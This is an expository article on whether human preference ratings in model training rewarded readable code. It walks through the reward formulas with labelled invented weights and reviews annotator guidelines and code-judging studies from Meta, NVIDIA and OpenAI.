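# Whether human preference ratings taught coding models to write readable code

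## The three training signals and what readable code means

Large language models write programs as they write prose, one token (a word, word fragment or symbol) at a time, drawing each from probabilities set by training. For coding models, three kinds of training matter most. Imitation training teaches a model to reproduce example text and code. Preference training teaches it to give answers that people, or a model of their preferences, would prefer. Test-based rewards reinforce programs that pass a set of automatic tests. Tests became central only recently. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", which covers test-based rewards, to autumn 2024, though smaller experiments had already used code execution as feedback. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu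 and colleagues, 2026) calls learning from unit tests a standard recipe.

Many people assume that human raters in the earlier period rewarded readable, maintainable code and that tests do not. The assumption about raters is true only if they noticed clear code and picked it, and if their picks then changed what the model writes.

### What each kind of training takes in

Imitation happens twice. In pretraining the model works through an enormous body of text, public code included. In supervised fine-tuning it works through a smaller set of prompts with model answers. Both stages minimise the same loss:

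$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, if there is one, and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the example, given the tokens before it. Tokens in variable names, comparison signs and comments all count equally. The loss does not depend on whether the program runs, and it reflects people's opinions of the program only insofar as someone chose the example.

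Preference training starts from preference ratings. A preference rating is a person's judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and sometimes of how much better. The people who give these ratings work in very different conditions. An annotator is paid to rate answers to help train or study a model. An arena voter is an unpaid user of a public comparison site such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), who picks the better of two anonymous answers. A working developer uses an AI tool on their own code while the tool records their choices. An LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to rate answers, can stand in for a person. The source of the labels determines which distinctions a model can learn from them, according to the account of reward modelling in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

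The usual next step is to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the coding model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Both methods train on preferences between whole answers, code and surrounding prose together, without the raters' reasons. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the preferred answer need only be better than the one beside it, and that both may be wrong.

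A test-based reward comes from running the program. Li and colleagues write the outcome of test $k$ on program $y$ as $s_k(y)$, equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the pass rate over $K$ tests as

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y)$$

The conventional reward is 1 if $r(y) = 1$ and 0 otherwise; a softer variant uses $r(y)$ itself. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a teaching version in about 25 lines of Python. The code saves the candidate program to a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1.0 if the test runner exits cleanly and 0.0 otherwise. The reward depends only on that exit status, so consistently renaming each variable to a single letter would not change it.

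*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) describes the test-based reward as reliable only when the test suite is complete and its expected outputs are trustworthy. The suite must also expose programs that look right but aren't, and *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) treats this requirement as a separate training problem.

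### One function, written twice

Suppose a shop takes 10% off any order of 100 or more. Here is a clear version of the function that computes the total:

```python
DISCOUNT_THRESHOLD = 100
DISCOUNT_RATE = 0.10

def order_total(prices):
    subtotal = sum(prices)
    if subtotal >= DISCOUNT_THRESHOLD:
        return subtotal * (1 - DISCOUNT_RATE)
    return subtotal
```

And here is a dense one:

```python
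def order_total(p): return sum(p)*(1-.1*(sum(p)>=100))
```

The two versions return the same total for any list of prices. The dense version works because Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0, so the multiplication turns the discount on or off. A programmer who knows the trick will read it in a few seconds. But Python's culture leans toward sparser code. *The Zen of Python* (Peters, 2004), a set of maxims for the language, includes "Sparse is better than dense" and "Readability counts".

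The two versions differ in readability, which is how easily a programmer can understand code by reading it. *Learning a Metric for Code Readability* (Buse and Weimer, 2010) defines it as a human judgement. Buse and Weimer had 120 students score 100 Java snippets, averaging 7.7 lines, from 1 to 5, and deliberately didn't define readability for them. A typical student's scores correlated moderately with the group average, at 0.55 on Spearman's rank measure, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Ratings are therefore noisy even when raters are judging only readability.

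Code that is easy to read is not always easy to understand. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* gives the example of `getCookie(url)`. Anyone can tell that the call returns a cookie, but a developer who doesn't know the library may miss what else it does. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) also treats readability and comprehensibility as closely related but not equivalent.

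Maintainability is how easily and safely people can change the code later. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010, as quoted by the software architecture site arc42, describes it in terms of how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify a product. Readability helps, but readable code can still be hard to maintain. If someone pastes the clear function into five files, each copy is as readable as before, but changing the discount now takes five edits, and it is easy to miss one. The dense one-liner, kept in a single place with good tests, may be safer to change. A rater can judge the readability of two short answers on the spot, but most of what makes code maintainable lies outside the snippet, in the rest of the project and in changes that nobody has asked for yet.

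Style means conventions, such as whether to write `order_total` or `orderTotal` and whether to use single or double quotation marks. Buse and Weimer distinguish it from readability because they see coding standards mainly as a way to make different people's code uniform. Correctness means that the program gives the right results, and ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023) places it under a separate quality, functional suitability.

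The remaining category is presentation, which covers everything around the code's logic that affects its appeal, such as the explanation, its tone and length, the layout of the answer and decorative comments. Comments can count as either readability or presentation. One that explains why the threshold is 100 helps the next programmer, while one that restates the line below it mostly makes the answer look thorough. The distinction can be unclear in practice. In a sample pair from *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), the heavily commented version of a Fibonacci function has the comment "if n is 1, return 0" directly above the code that does this. Some raters will find this clearer and others cluttered.

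### From choices to scores

Reward models usually rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $s$, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores. Training a reward model means finding scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the rated pairs.

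To follow readability through this formula, let the score be a weighted sum of three properties, correctness $c$, readability $r$ and presentation $p$:

$$s = w_c\,c + w_r\,r + w_p\,p$$

The sum is a simplification, since real reward models are neural networks with no explicit weight for each feature. Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo* teaches the subject with a similar simplification, a linear score over features of the answer such as verbosity. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) take the idea further in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They split real-world verdicts, such as whether maintainers merged a proposed code change, into a part that programs can check, a part that written criteria can capture, a remainder that only a model trained on the judgements themselves can predict, and noise. In software engineering that remainder was 8–28%,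 depending on the task. Human choices about code therefore do reflect something that neither tests nor a written rubric would capture, though it need not be readability.

The Bradley–Terry model also makes assumptions that ratings of code could easily violate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, and no annotator differs systematically from another. The RLHF Book lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes real preferences as "multidimensional, squashed into one number". This is the difficulty for code, because the same number has to reflect readability and everything else a rater liked.

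If two answers are equally correct and equally well presented, those terms cancel and their scores differ by $w_r(r_A - r_B)$. The ratings carry a readability signal if $w_r$ is positive, because the more readable answer then gets the higher reward. If $w_r$ is zero, the ratings carry no such signal, even if readable code often wins for other reasons. Mokhova and colleagues collected pairs that come close to matching on correctness and presentation. Both programs work, and they differ in commenting, modularity, complexity or readability.

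### Three answers and some invented weights

As an illustration, the shop's request might get three answers. Answer A is the clear function above and answer B is the dense one, both without commentary. Answer C is A's code with `>` instead of `>=`, so a customer who spends exactly 100 pays full price. It comes with a long, confident explanation of how the function handles discounts.

Each property is either 1 or 0. The weights are invented and aren't based on measurements. Readability has a weight of 0.3, and presentation has a weight of 1. Correctness has a weight of 2 for a rater who runs the code and 0.5 for a rater who only reads it.

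| Answer | Correct | Clear | Long explanation | Score, code run | Score, code only read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

A scores 0.3 higher than B in both columns, so raters prefer A 57% of the time whether or not they run the code. This readability signal is real but faint, and it would take about 350 such comparisons to distinguish it reliably from a coin toss (80% power at the 5% significance level).

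Whether raters run the code changes which of C and B they prefer. Raters who run it prefer C 33% of the time, since σ(1.3 − 2.0) = σ(−0.7). Raters who only read it prefer C 69% of the time, since σ(1.3 − 0.5) = σ(0.8), even though C is broken. C is also the more readable program, but with the readability weight at zero, it would still beat B 62% of the time because of its explanation. Counting how often clear code beat dense code would therefore overstate raters' taste for clarity. Win rates for readable code are weak evidence that raters value readability unless somebody has matched the answers on correctness and presentation.

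### Where the signal can get lost

Between a rater's screen and the trained model there are five places where a readability signal can fade or drown.

1. The question. Instructions that ask only which answer is more helpful, or more correct, may leave readability as a tie-breaker or leave it out.

2. The inspection. A rater who reads the explanation and skims the code can't reward clarity they never noticed. And a rater who doesn't run the code gives correctness less weight, which is the whole difference between the two score columns above.

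3. The filtering of labels. Teams commonly reduce graded ratings to a plain win or loss, and Lambert reports that they expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Suppose a team puts each pair to three raters and keeps only unanimous verdicts. With the invented weights, about 27% of A–B pairs survive, against roughly two thirds of pairs where the only difference is a bug that the raters caught by running the code. The surviving A–B labels are cleaner, with 71% favouring A, but far fewer of them are left.

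4. The reward model. Its training data contain whole answers and verdicts, so it has to infer which feature earned each win. If clear programs mostly arrive with long explanations, the data fit a taste for explanations just as well as a taste for clear code.

5. The optimisation. The coding model moves towards whatever raises the score, and under these weights one unit of presentation is worth more than three of readability.

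Preference training normally maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the starting model. Lambert derives the solution, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{s/\beta}$, where s is the answer's score, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equally often, and the scores come from raters who only read the code. With β = 1, the trained model gives the broken answer C 49% of the time. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.25, it gives C 85% of the time, even though the readability signal is preserved and A is still more than three times as common as B. With scores from raters who run the code, the same β = 0.25 gives A 76% of the time and C about 1%.

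### The same answers under tests and imitation

A test suite runs the three programs on three cases: prices of 20 and 30 should total 50, two prices of 60 should total 108, and two prices of 50 should total 90. A and B pass all three and score 1. C fails the last case and scores 0, and its explanation adds nothing to the score because the tests don't check it.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The resulting value determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that answer. For A, B and C, the values are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. Basing the reward on pass rate would give C two thirds of a point, but the three values would be the same after the division. Training reinforces the clear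 and dense answers equally, so any preference between them has to come from earlier training or from clear code tending to pass more often.

Without the test at exactly 100, all three answers score 1. Li and colleagues note that a group with identical rewards produces no gradient, so the model learns nothing from the problem and isn't penalized for the bug.

Imitation training teaches the model to copy examples without ranking them. Training on A shifts the model towards named constants and a plain `if`, while training on B shifts it towards one-liners. From C, it picks up the clear layout, the confident explanation and the missing character together. For the code alone, imitation separates the programs in almost the opposite way to testing. A and C differ in a single symbol, so their losses are nearly the same, while A and B share hardly a line, though no test can separate them. How far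 imitation favours readable code therefore depends on who wrote the examples and who selected them. A model that has closely learned a collection with seven programs like B for every three like A will write the dense version about seven times in ten.

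## What annotators were asked to judge

Instructions determine which differences between two programs annotators should consider. Annotators may reward readable code out of habit even if the instructions don't mention it, but a team that wants the ratings to reflect readability has to ask annotators to judge it.

### Meta's protocol for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024), Meta's technical report on a family of language models, describes how the company collected preference ratings. At each turn of a conversation, annotators compared answers from two different models, which Meta could train on different data and with different recipes so that one might be stronger at code. They picked the better answer and rated it marginally better, slightly better, better or significantly better than the other. Meta then encouraged them to improve the winner, either by editing it directly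 or by giving the model feedback and letting it revise. Some of the data therefore ranks three answers, with the edited version first, the original winner second and the loser last.

Coding made up 6.93% of the comparisons, while general English made up 82%. Coding answers averaged 463 tokens, compared with 271 for general English. To get better coding answers, Meta trained a separate "code expert" by continuing to pretrain its main model on a trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. Meta collected new ratings in each of six rounds and gave its annotators feedback as it went.

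Meta's account of these steps contains no criteria for judging a program, and the labels don't record the annotators' reasons. So readability is absent from the protocol as Meta described it, though not necessarily from the annotators' minds. (Meta did deal with code style elsewhere, through prompts and a filter for its fine-tuning examples.)

The editing step looks like the best chance for readability to affect the rankings in this design. If an annotator only gave the variables in a working program better names, the edited and original versions would be equally correct and identical outside the code, so ranking one above the other would reflect only the change in names. Meta doesn't report how often annotators made edits like this.

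### What the label filter removes

Meta trained its reward model and ran DPO only on pairs marked "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs with similar answers. This filter may have removed some pairs that could teach readability, where both programs work and one is merely clearer, but it probably didn't remove all of them. Meta did not report the filter's effect on such pairs.

Some arithmetic with the invented weights from the discount example shows why. The Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to a rater who feels the true gap between two scores plus some random noise, and who picks whichever answer comes out ahead. Suppose that this rater marks an answer "better" or stronger only when the felt gap is larger than 2 in either direction. For a true gap of $d$, the chance that the pair survives the filter is

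$$P(\text{kept}) = \sigma(d-2) + \sigma(-d-2)$$

The clear and dense functions differ by 0.3, and 25% of those pairs pass the filter. Two answers that differ only by a bug, which the rater found by running the code, have a gap of 2, and 52% of those pairs pass. The filter is therefore about twice as likely to keep a bug pair as a clarity pair. The remaining clarity labels are also slightly less noisy, with 63% favouring the clear version instead of 57%. The cut-off of 2 is invented, as are the weights, and a higher cut-off would remove more of the clarity pairs.

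Better evidence comes from NVIDIA, a chip maker that also trains language models and publishes human ratings under the name HelpSteer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released more than 40,000 comparisons along with the general guidelines for annotators. Their scale has three strengths, and the guidelines define each one for cases where clarity makes the difference:

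| Label | Difference in clarity that earns it | Would Meta have kept the pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | Minor differences in clarity or formatting | No |
| Better | Both answers correct, one significantly clearer or better formatted | Yes |
| Much better | Major differences in readability and formatting | Yes |

An annotator following these rules could reasonably mark the clear discount function "better" than the one-liner, and the pair would then pass a filter like Meta's. A large enough gap in readability gets the same label as a major mistake in one of the answers.

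This is limited evidence about Meta. Meta's scale had two steps below "better" where NVIDIA's has one, so its annotators had more room to give a difference in clarity a rating that was discarded. NVIDIA's definitions also cover whole answers and mention formatting alongside clarity, so a "better" rating may reflect tidy bullet points.

A filter on preference strength also removes few pairs when annotators rarely choose "slightly". In NVIDIA's code data, the labels cluster around "better" in both directions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendor, the data-labelling company Scale AI, had trained its annotators to give firm verdicts, because a second vendor's annotators hedged more, though their prompts may have been easier. Most plausibly, Meta lost many pairs whose responses differed slightly in clarity and kept some that differed greatly.

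### Comments and coding style in NVIDIA's code data

HelpSteer3-Preference is the most useful of these datasets for the question of readability because a substantial part of it is about code. It has 8,857 code comparisons in 14 programming languages, 38% of them in Python. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had volunteered by April 2023. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt.

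Scale AI recruited the code annotators and required work experience in software engineering. About a quarter were in the United States (compared with 57% of the annotators for general prompts), a fifth in India and 15% in Egypt. NVIDIA let them search the web but banned help from language models. The printed guidelines don't mention running the code.

On top of the general guidelines, NVIDIA asked these annotators to assess whether the code had enough comments "for readability" and whether it followed established coding styles, with Google's style guides as the reference. These criteria capture readability only narrowly, since comments can be mere presentation and style is not the same as readability. They cover variable names and the structure of functions only as far as a style guide does. The paper's one-sentence summary of the code instructions doesn't mention how hard the program would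 be to change later, but NVIDIA printed only the general guidelines in full.

Those general guidelines order the criteria by priority. Overall helpfulness comes first and drives the strength of the preference, followed by correctness and completeness, then coherence and clarity. Length and complexity of language normally shouldn't affect the ranking except to break ties. Under clarity, annotators should generally favour answers that are easier to understand, add relevant explanations, or are more readable because they use paragraphs, lists and tables. "Readable" therefore refers partly to the text around the program. An annotator who found the code unclear but the explanation clear had to give one clarity rating for both.

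Annotators also wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice, and Wang and colleagues searched these justifications for keywords. In the code data, 55% contained a word about correctness, such as "accurate" or "error", and 54% contained one about coherence, such as "clear", "confusing" or "structure". Words about length and detail appeared in 38%, compared with 31% for general prompts, and words about simplicity or difficulty appeared in 12.5%, compared with 8.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute both differences to the instructions on comments and style.

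The instructions may well have had some effect, but the comparison with general prompts overstates it. Annotators for science and mathematics prompts, who had no such instructions, used words about length in 33.5% of justifications and words about simplicity in 10.7%. The rates for coding prompts were 4.5 and 1.8 percentage points higher. Annotators mentioned clarity about as often as correctness, but "clear" could describe either the code or the explanation below it, and the counts don't distinguish between the two.

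The changes people made when they could rewrite the answers are more revealing. For *HelpSteer3*, a companion project on the same prompts and answers, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators write feedback and gave it to a separate group of editors. They encouraged the code annotators to address whether the code had enough comments to describe it and whether it followed Google's best practices. Editing lengthened the code answers by an average of 782 characters, or about 35%, compared with 34 characters for answers to general prompts. Wang and colleagues think the editors were probably adding comments and explanation, or handling cases the original program had missed, such as making it work on Windows as well as Unix.

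Asking for readability in this form seems to have produced more text. The preferred answers in the code comparisons were also longer, by 19% on average, even though under the general guidelines annotators should lean slightly towards the shorter of two tied answers. Some of the extra text surely helps the next programmer. But a model that learned from these ratings to write more comments would not thereby have learned to write functions that need few.

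NVIDIA's processing of the labels also reduced the influence of close calls, though by a different method from Meta's. Three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 to 3, with no zero. The team kept the three scores that agreed most, dropped the pair if those differed by more than 2, and rounded their average to the nearest whole number. NVIDIA kept pairs that rounded to zero in the public release but didn't use them to train the reward model.

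If two annotators find the clear version slightly better and one finds it slightly worse, their scores of 1, 1 and −1 average a third, which rounds to zero. If one of the first two had given a 2 instead, the spread would be 3 and the pair would be dropped. A pair reaches the reward model only if the three retained annotators agree on the winner. This is close to the unanimity rule in the discount example, but less strict because the best three of five scores are chosen. A slight preference counts in full if all three share it, so NVIDIA's rule gives more weight than Meta's to slight but widely shared preferences, and less to those that divide programmers.

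### General instructions applied to code

In earlier schemes, annotators judged the general quality of answers and had to work out for themselves what that meant for a program. The best known is OpenAI's scheme for InstructGPT, the model family that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI. A contractor gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction or gave harmful advice. The contractor then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

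In the instructions excerpted in the paper, OpenAI asked annotators for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. The first example of helpfulness is writing in clear language, and another is avoiding long or rambling answers. The excerpt comes from the final evaluations, where truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness. OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data. Nothing in the excerpt is about code, though "clear language" could be stretched to include clear programs.

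OpenAI wasn't really collecting opinions about code at this point. It sorted customers' prompts into ten categories, none of which was programming, and in one of its example prompts the user pastes in some Java and asks only what language it is. OpenAI chose contractors partly for their ability to spot sensitive content and their agreement with its researchers' rankings, and none of the tests it listed involved programming. Ouyang and colleagues say that instructions to summarise code or answer questions about it were very rare in the fine-tuning data, and they treat the model's success at such tasks as a sign that it had generalised from other kinds of instruction.

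The ranking screen encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, and OpenAI dropped ties before training. If a contractor considered two working programs equally good, that comparison did not affect the reward model. Readability could influence training through a pair of otherwise equal programs only if the contractor considered clarity enough reason to rank one above the other.

*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) leaves even more to the individual. It gave annotators an eight-point slider between two answers and defined "helpful" as whatever they personally found more useful. Annotators who didn't know the topic could do some light research or skip the task. The document, which draws partly on OpenAI's instructions, doesn't mention code. Under instructions like these, how much readability counts depends on the annotator. A maintainer of a large project might reward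 a tidy function, while someone who wants a snippet to paste once has little reason to.

For NVIDIA's first dataset, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 annotators in the United States scored each answer on its own, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Complexity meant intellectual depth (whether anyone with basic language skills could have written the answer or whether it took an expert), not how tangled any code was. Verbosity meant the amount of detail. Coherence, defined as consistency and clarity of expression, was the closest to readability. The prompts covered tasks such as summarising, rewriting and answering questions, with no category for code.

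When annotators scored each quality separately, correctness correlated with overall helpfulness at 0.85, coherence at 0.63, and complexity and verbosity at around 0.25 each. Clearer prose tended to be rated more helpful, but correct answers may also tend to be coherent, and these figures don't separate the two.

Annotators also had trouble agreeing on clarity. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA used about 1,000 annotators and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. At first, kappa was 0.47 for correctness and only 0.17 for coherence. NVIDIA and Scale AI then clarified edge cases, including whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. After these changes and substantial filtering, kappa was 0.79 for correctness and 0.43 for coherence. Detailed guidance seems to help, but annotators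 still agreed much less on clarity than on correctness. They would probably also disagree about code readability if the instructions didn't define it.

The next release, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), added direct comparisons, and NVIDIA told annotators to focus on the "substance" of answers. Annotators mentioned stylistic factors in only 5.9% of their written justifications, which NVIDIA took as a sign that the guidance worked. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people don't always write down what swayed them. The dataset excluded code prompts. For code, "substance" would have been ambiguous, because an annotator could treat good naming as part of a program's substance or as surface style to ignore.

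### Correct or wrong, one line at a time

Wong and Tan (2025), in *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*, had a crowd of annotators mark each line of a program "correct" or "wrong" instead of choosing which answer was better. Their method computes a reward from these marks without a separate reward model.

Because some annotators are more reliable than others, the method first gives them programs whose correctness is already known and estimates each person's probability $p_i$ of marking a line rightly. It then combines their marks by Bayes' rule. Let $\epsilon_i$ be 1 if annotator $i$ marks the line correct and −1 if they mark it wrong. Starting from even odds, and assuming that annotators err independently, the probability that the line is correct is

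$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \epsilon_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)$$

Suppose two annotators who are right 70% of the time mark a line correct, and one who is right 90% of the time marks it wrong. The log-odds sum to 0.85 + 0.85 − 2.20 = −0.50, which gives a 38% probability that the line is correct, so the more reliable annotator outweighs the other two.

For the discount functions, careful annotators would mark every line of the clear version correct, as well as the single line of the dense one. They would mark down only the version with `>` in place of `>=`. The reward is therefore close to what a good test suite would give, except that it also locates the mistake. Wong and Tan list readability among the qualities human involvement could improve in generated code, but annotators had no way to record that a correct line was baffling. A third mark for confusing lines would have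 been a fairly direct way to collect that information.

### What remains unpublished

Most of the instructions given to paid annotators for judging code are not public. Meta described its rating scale but gave no criteria for code, and NVIDIA summarised its code instructions in one sentence. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. According to his book, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it; the HelpSteer sets are the largest recent releases of their kind. Part of the reason is commercial. Developers and vendors agree on long, detailed instructions for each project, and the vendors' default contracts often forbid customers to release what they bought.

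Even less is known about the proprietary models. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, either directly or through vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI. Lambert writes that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from other models. These companies may give annotators a careful definition of maintainable code or no definition at all.

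Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, an undated customer guide from a company that supplies annotators, lists a coding standard as one possible part of a code project's style guide. It also offers general grading criteria, including accuracy, clarity and conciseness, but only for tasks other than coding. Readability is implied at most, and the customer decides whether to spell it out. That choice matters because Mercor also tells customers that models pick up the stylistic preferences of the people who do the ranking.

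Mercor expects the instructions to change throughout a project as annotators run into unforeseen cases, and it advises customers to number each version and record which one applied to each task. Without that record, even a complete set of guidelines from a large laboratory would be hard to interpret, because the laboratory might have added a rule about readable code after annotators had rated most of the pairs.

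## Whether annotators ran the code or read it

Even with clear instructions, a rater comparing two programs has to decide whether to run them, read them, or do both. Running the discount function on two prices of 50 exposes the bug in the version with `>`, whereas a rater who only reads the code has to notice a missing character. But a rater has to read code to judge whether it is clear. Little is public about how commercial annotators inspected code, so the best evidence comes from studies that recorded how people worked.

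### Eighteen developers and pairs with a known answer

The most detailed study of this kind is *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). It mainly presents CodeFavor, a method for training models to judge code, but it also measures how well people judge code. Eighteen software developers compared pairs of programs. Two thirds of them had computer science degrees, 95% had more than two years of programming experience, and 43% rated themselves advanced in Python.

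Most of the pairs had a known answer. In 660 pairs, one program was a correct human-written solution and the other was a model's attempt that had failed tests. Another 352 pairs compared a fast program with a slow one, judged by the number of processor instructions. The last 207 compared a program in which an automatic analyser had flagged a security flaw with a repaired version. Liu and colleagues removed comments from all these pairs by default because they thought comments shouldn't affect the outcome.

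Three developers judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. A verdict that the programs were equal earned half a point, so the published scores combine two kinds of failure: picking the wrong program and seeing no difference. The paper gives enough detail to separate them:

| Property | Score | Right program | No winner | Wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
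| Efficiency | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

When judging correctness, the developers seldom chose the broken program. More often, they failed to notice that one of the two was broken. On security, they missed the difference in almost three quarters of the pairs. Yet no developer reported low confidence on any of the three properties, and they gave 19% of the security verdicts with "very high" confidence. The best language model Liu and colleagues tried in 2024 scored 99.5% on the same security pairs, so the source code contained enough evidence for a reader who knew what to look for.

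Developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each pair, with averages of about 6.8 minutes for correctness and 9 for the other two properties. One judgement in a hundred took longer than 26 minutes.

The developers were most confident about correctness. Their notes suggest this was partly because they could test the programs by hand, whereas judging speed and security takes specialist knowledge. Liu and colleagues don't count how many developers ran the code, or how often. The 84.9% therefore comes from careful developers who mixed reading with some testing, and we can't tell from it how much the testing added.

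### Mistakes that a run would and wouldn't catch

One of the paper's worked examples shows what running the code can reveal. The task is to count the even and odd digits in an integer. The first program goes through the digits as text. The second strips off one digit at a time until the number reaches zero, so if the input is 0 it reports no digits. All three developers called the programs equal, after five, six and seven minutes, and one of them was very confident. Running the code once on the input 0 would have shown that the programs weren't equal, but the developers would have had to think of trying 0.

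Other differences don't show up in an ordinary run. In one efficiency pair, both programs count the digits in a string. One calls Python's built-in counting function ten times, and the other loops through the string once. All three developers chose the loop, although the built-in function is faster because it runs as optimised C code. Both programs print the same number, so a developer would have had to time them to notice the difference. In a security pair, all three preferred a program that passes its input to the system's command shell, where an attacker could add a command. With normal input, that program works as well as the safe one.

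The scores also allow a rough check on the discount example, which gave correctness an invented weight of 2 for a rater who runs the code and 0.5 for one who only reads it. If the three developers err independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

Setting this to 0.849 gives $p \approx 0.75$, which is a weight of about 1.1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, since σ(1.1) ≈ 0.75. If the developers tend to make the same mistakes, as they did in the examples above, a single developer's accuracy is closer to 84.9% and the weight closer to 1.7. These developers therefore fall between the two imaginary raters. Most annotators would probably give correctness less weight than this, because they have to consider other things when forming an overall preference, whereas Liu and colleagues asked these developers only about correctness.

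### Agreement when there is no right answer

For a further set of pairs, Liu and colleagues asked the developers which program they would use, an open question much closer to ordinary preference rating. The developers could skip a pair if they saw a tie. One model, DeepSeek V2, had written eight solutions to each of 309 programming tasks, and the researchers kept the two whose text differed most.

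The three developers didn't conflict on only 145 pairs, or 47%. Three people tossing coins would agree on about 25% of pairs, so the developers shared some taste. Liu and colleagues don't say how many of the other 164 pairs were ties and how many were disagreements. They note that the two programs sometimes had different strengths, so the recorded preference was one of several reasonable judgements.

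These 145 pairs are weak evidence that the developers preferred clear code. The procedure did not ensure that both programs worked, so the developers may have agreed because one program had an obvious bug. The pairs most likely to isolate readability, those with two working programs that differ mainly in clarity, were also the easiest for developers to skip or disagree on.

### Paid reviewers at OpenAI

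OpenAI's study of code review comes closer to commercial annotation. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) drew their reviewers from the contractors who supplied training data for ChatGPT. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, look up reference manuals and decline a task, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer.

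Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each bug as if they had caught it themselves. The researchers kept only the largest block of code from each answer, so a confident explanation around it couldn't distract anyone. A reviewer then wrote a critique of the code, and other contractors judged whether it mentioned the inserted bug.

Ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code, both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the paid reviewers did, even though the contractors who inserted the bugs had tried to choose ones that a model would miss at least once in three attempts. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the reviewers caught fewer, in order of importance: they made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the relevant library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. They also think one could surely find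 people who could beat the models of the time.

Some reviewers started from a draft critique by CriticGPT, which they could cut, edit or extend. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues also used a set of easier bugs that ordinary raters had already found in ChatGPT's answers. On this set, contractors preferred the assisted critiques to the unassisted ones 60.4% of the time.

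The reviewers' results suggest that raters who are allowed to run code can still miss its bugs, even when they have most of an hour. They have to choose inputs that expose the bugs and know how the program should handle those inputs.

In a smaller experiment, contractors from the same pool couldn't run code. They had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem passed its tests. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and critiques from a model didn't help significantly. The experiment shows that people who only read code can fail to tell a working program from a broken one. It doesn't isolate the effect of running code, because the problems were harder than everyday coding requests and the contractors had less time.

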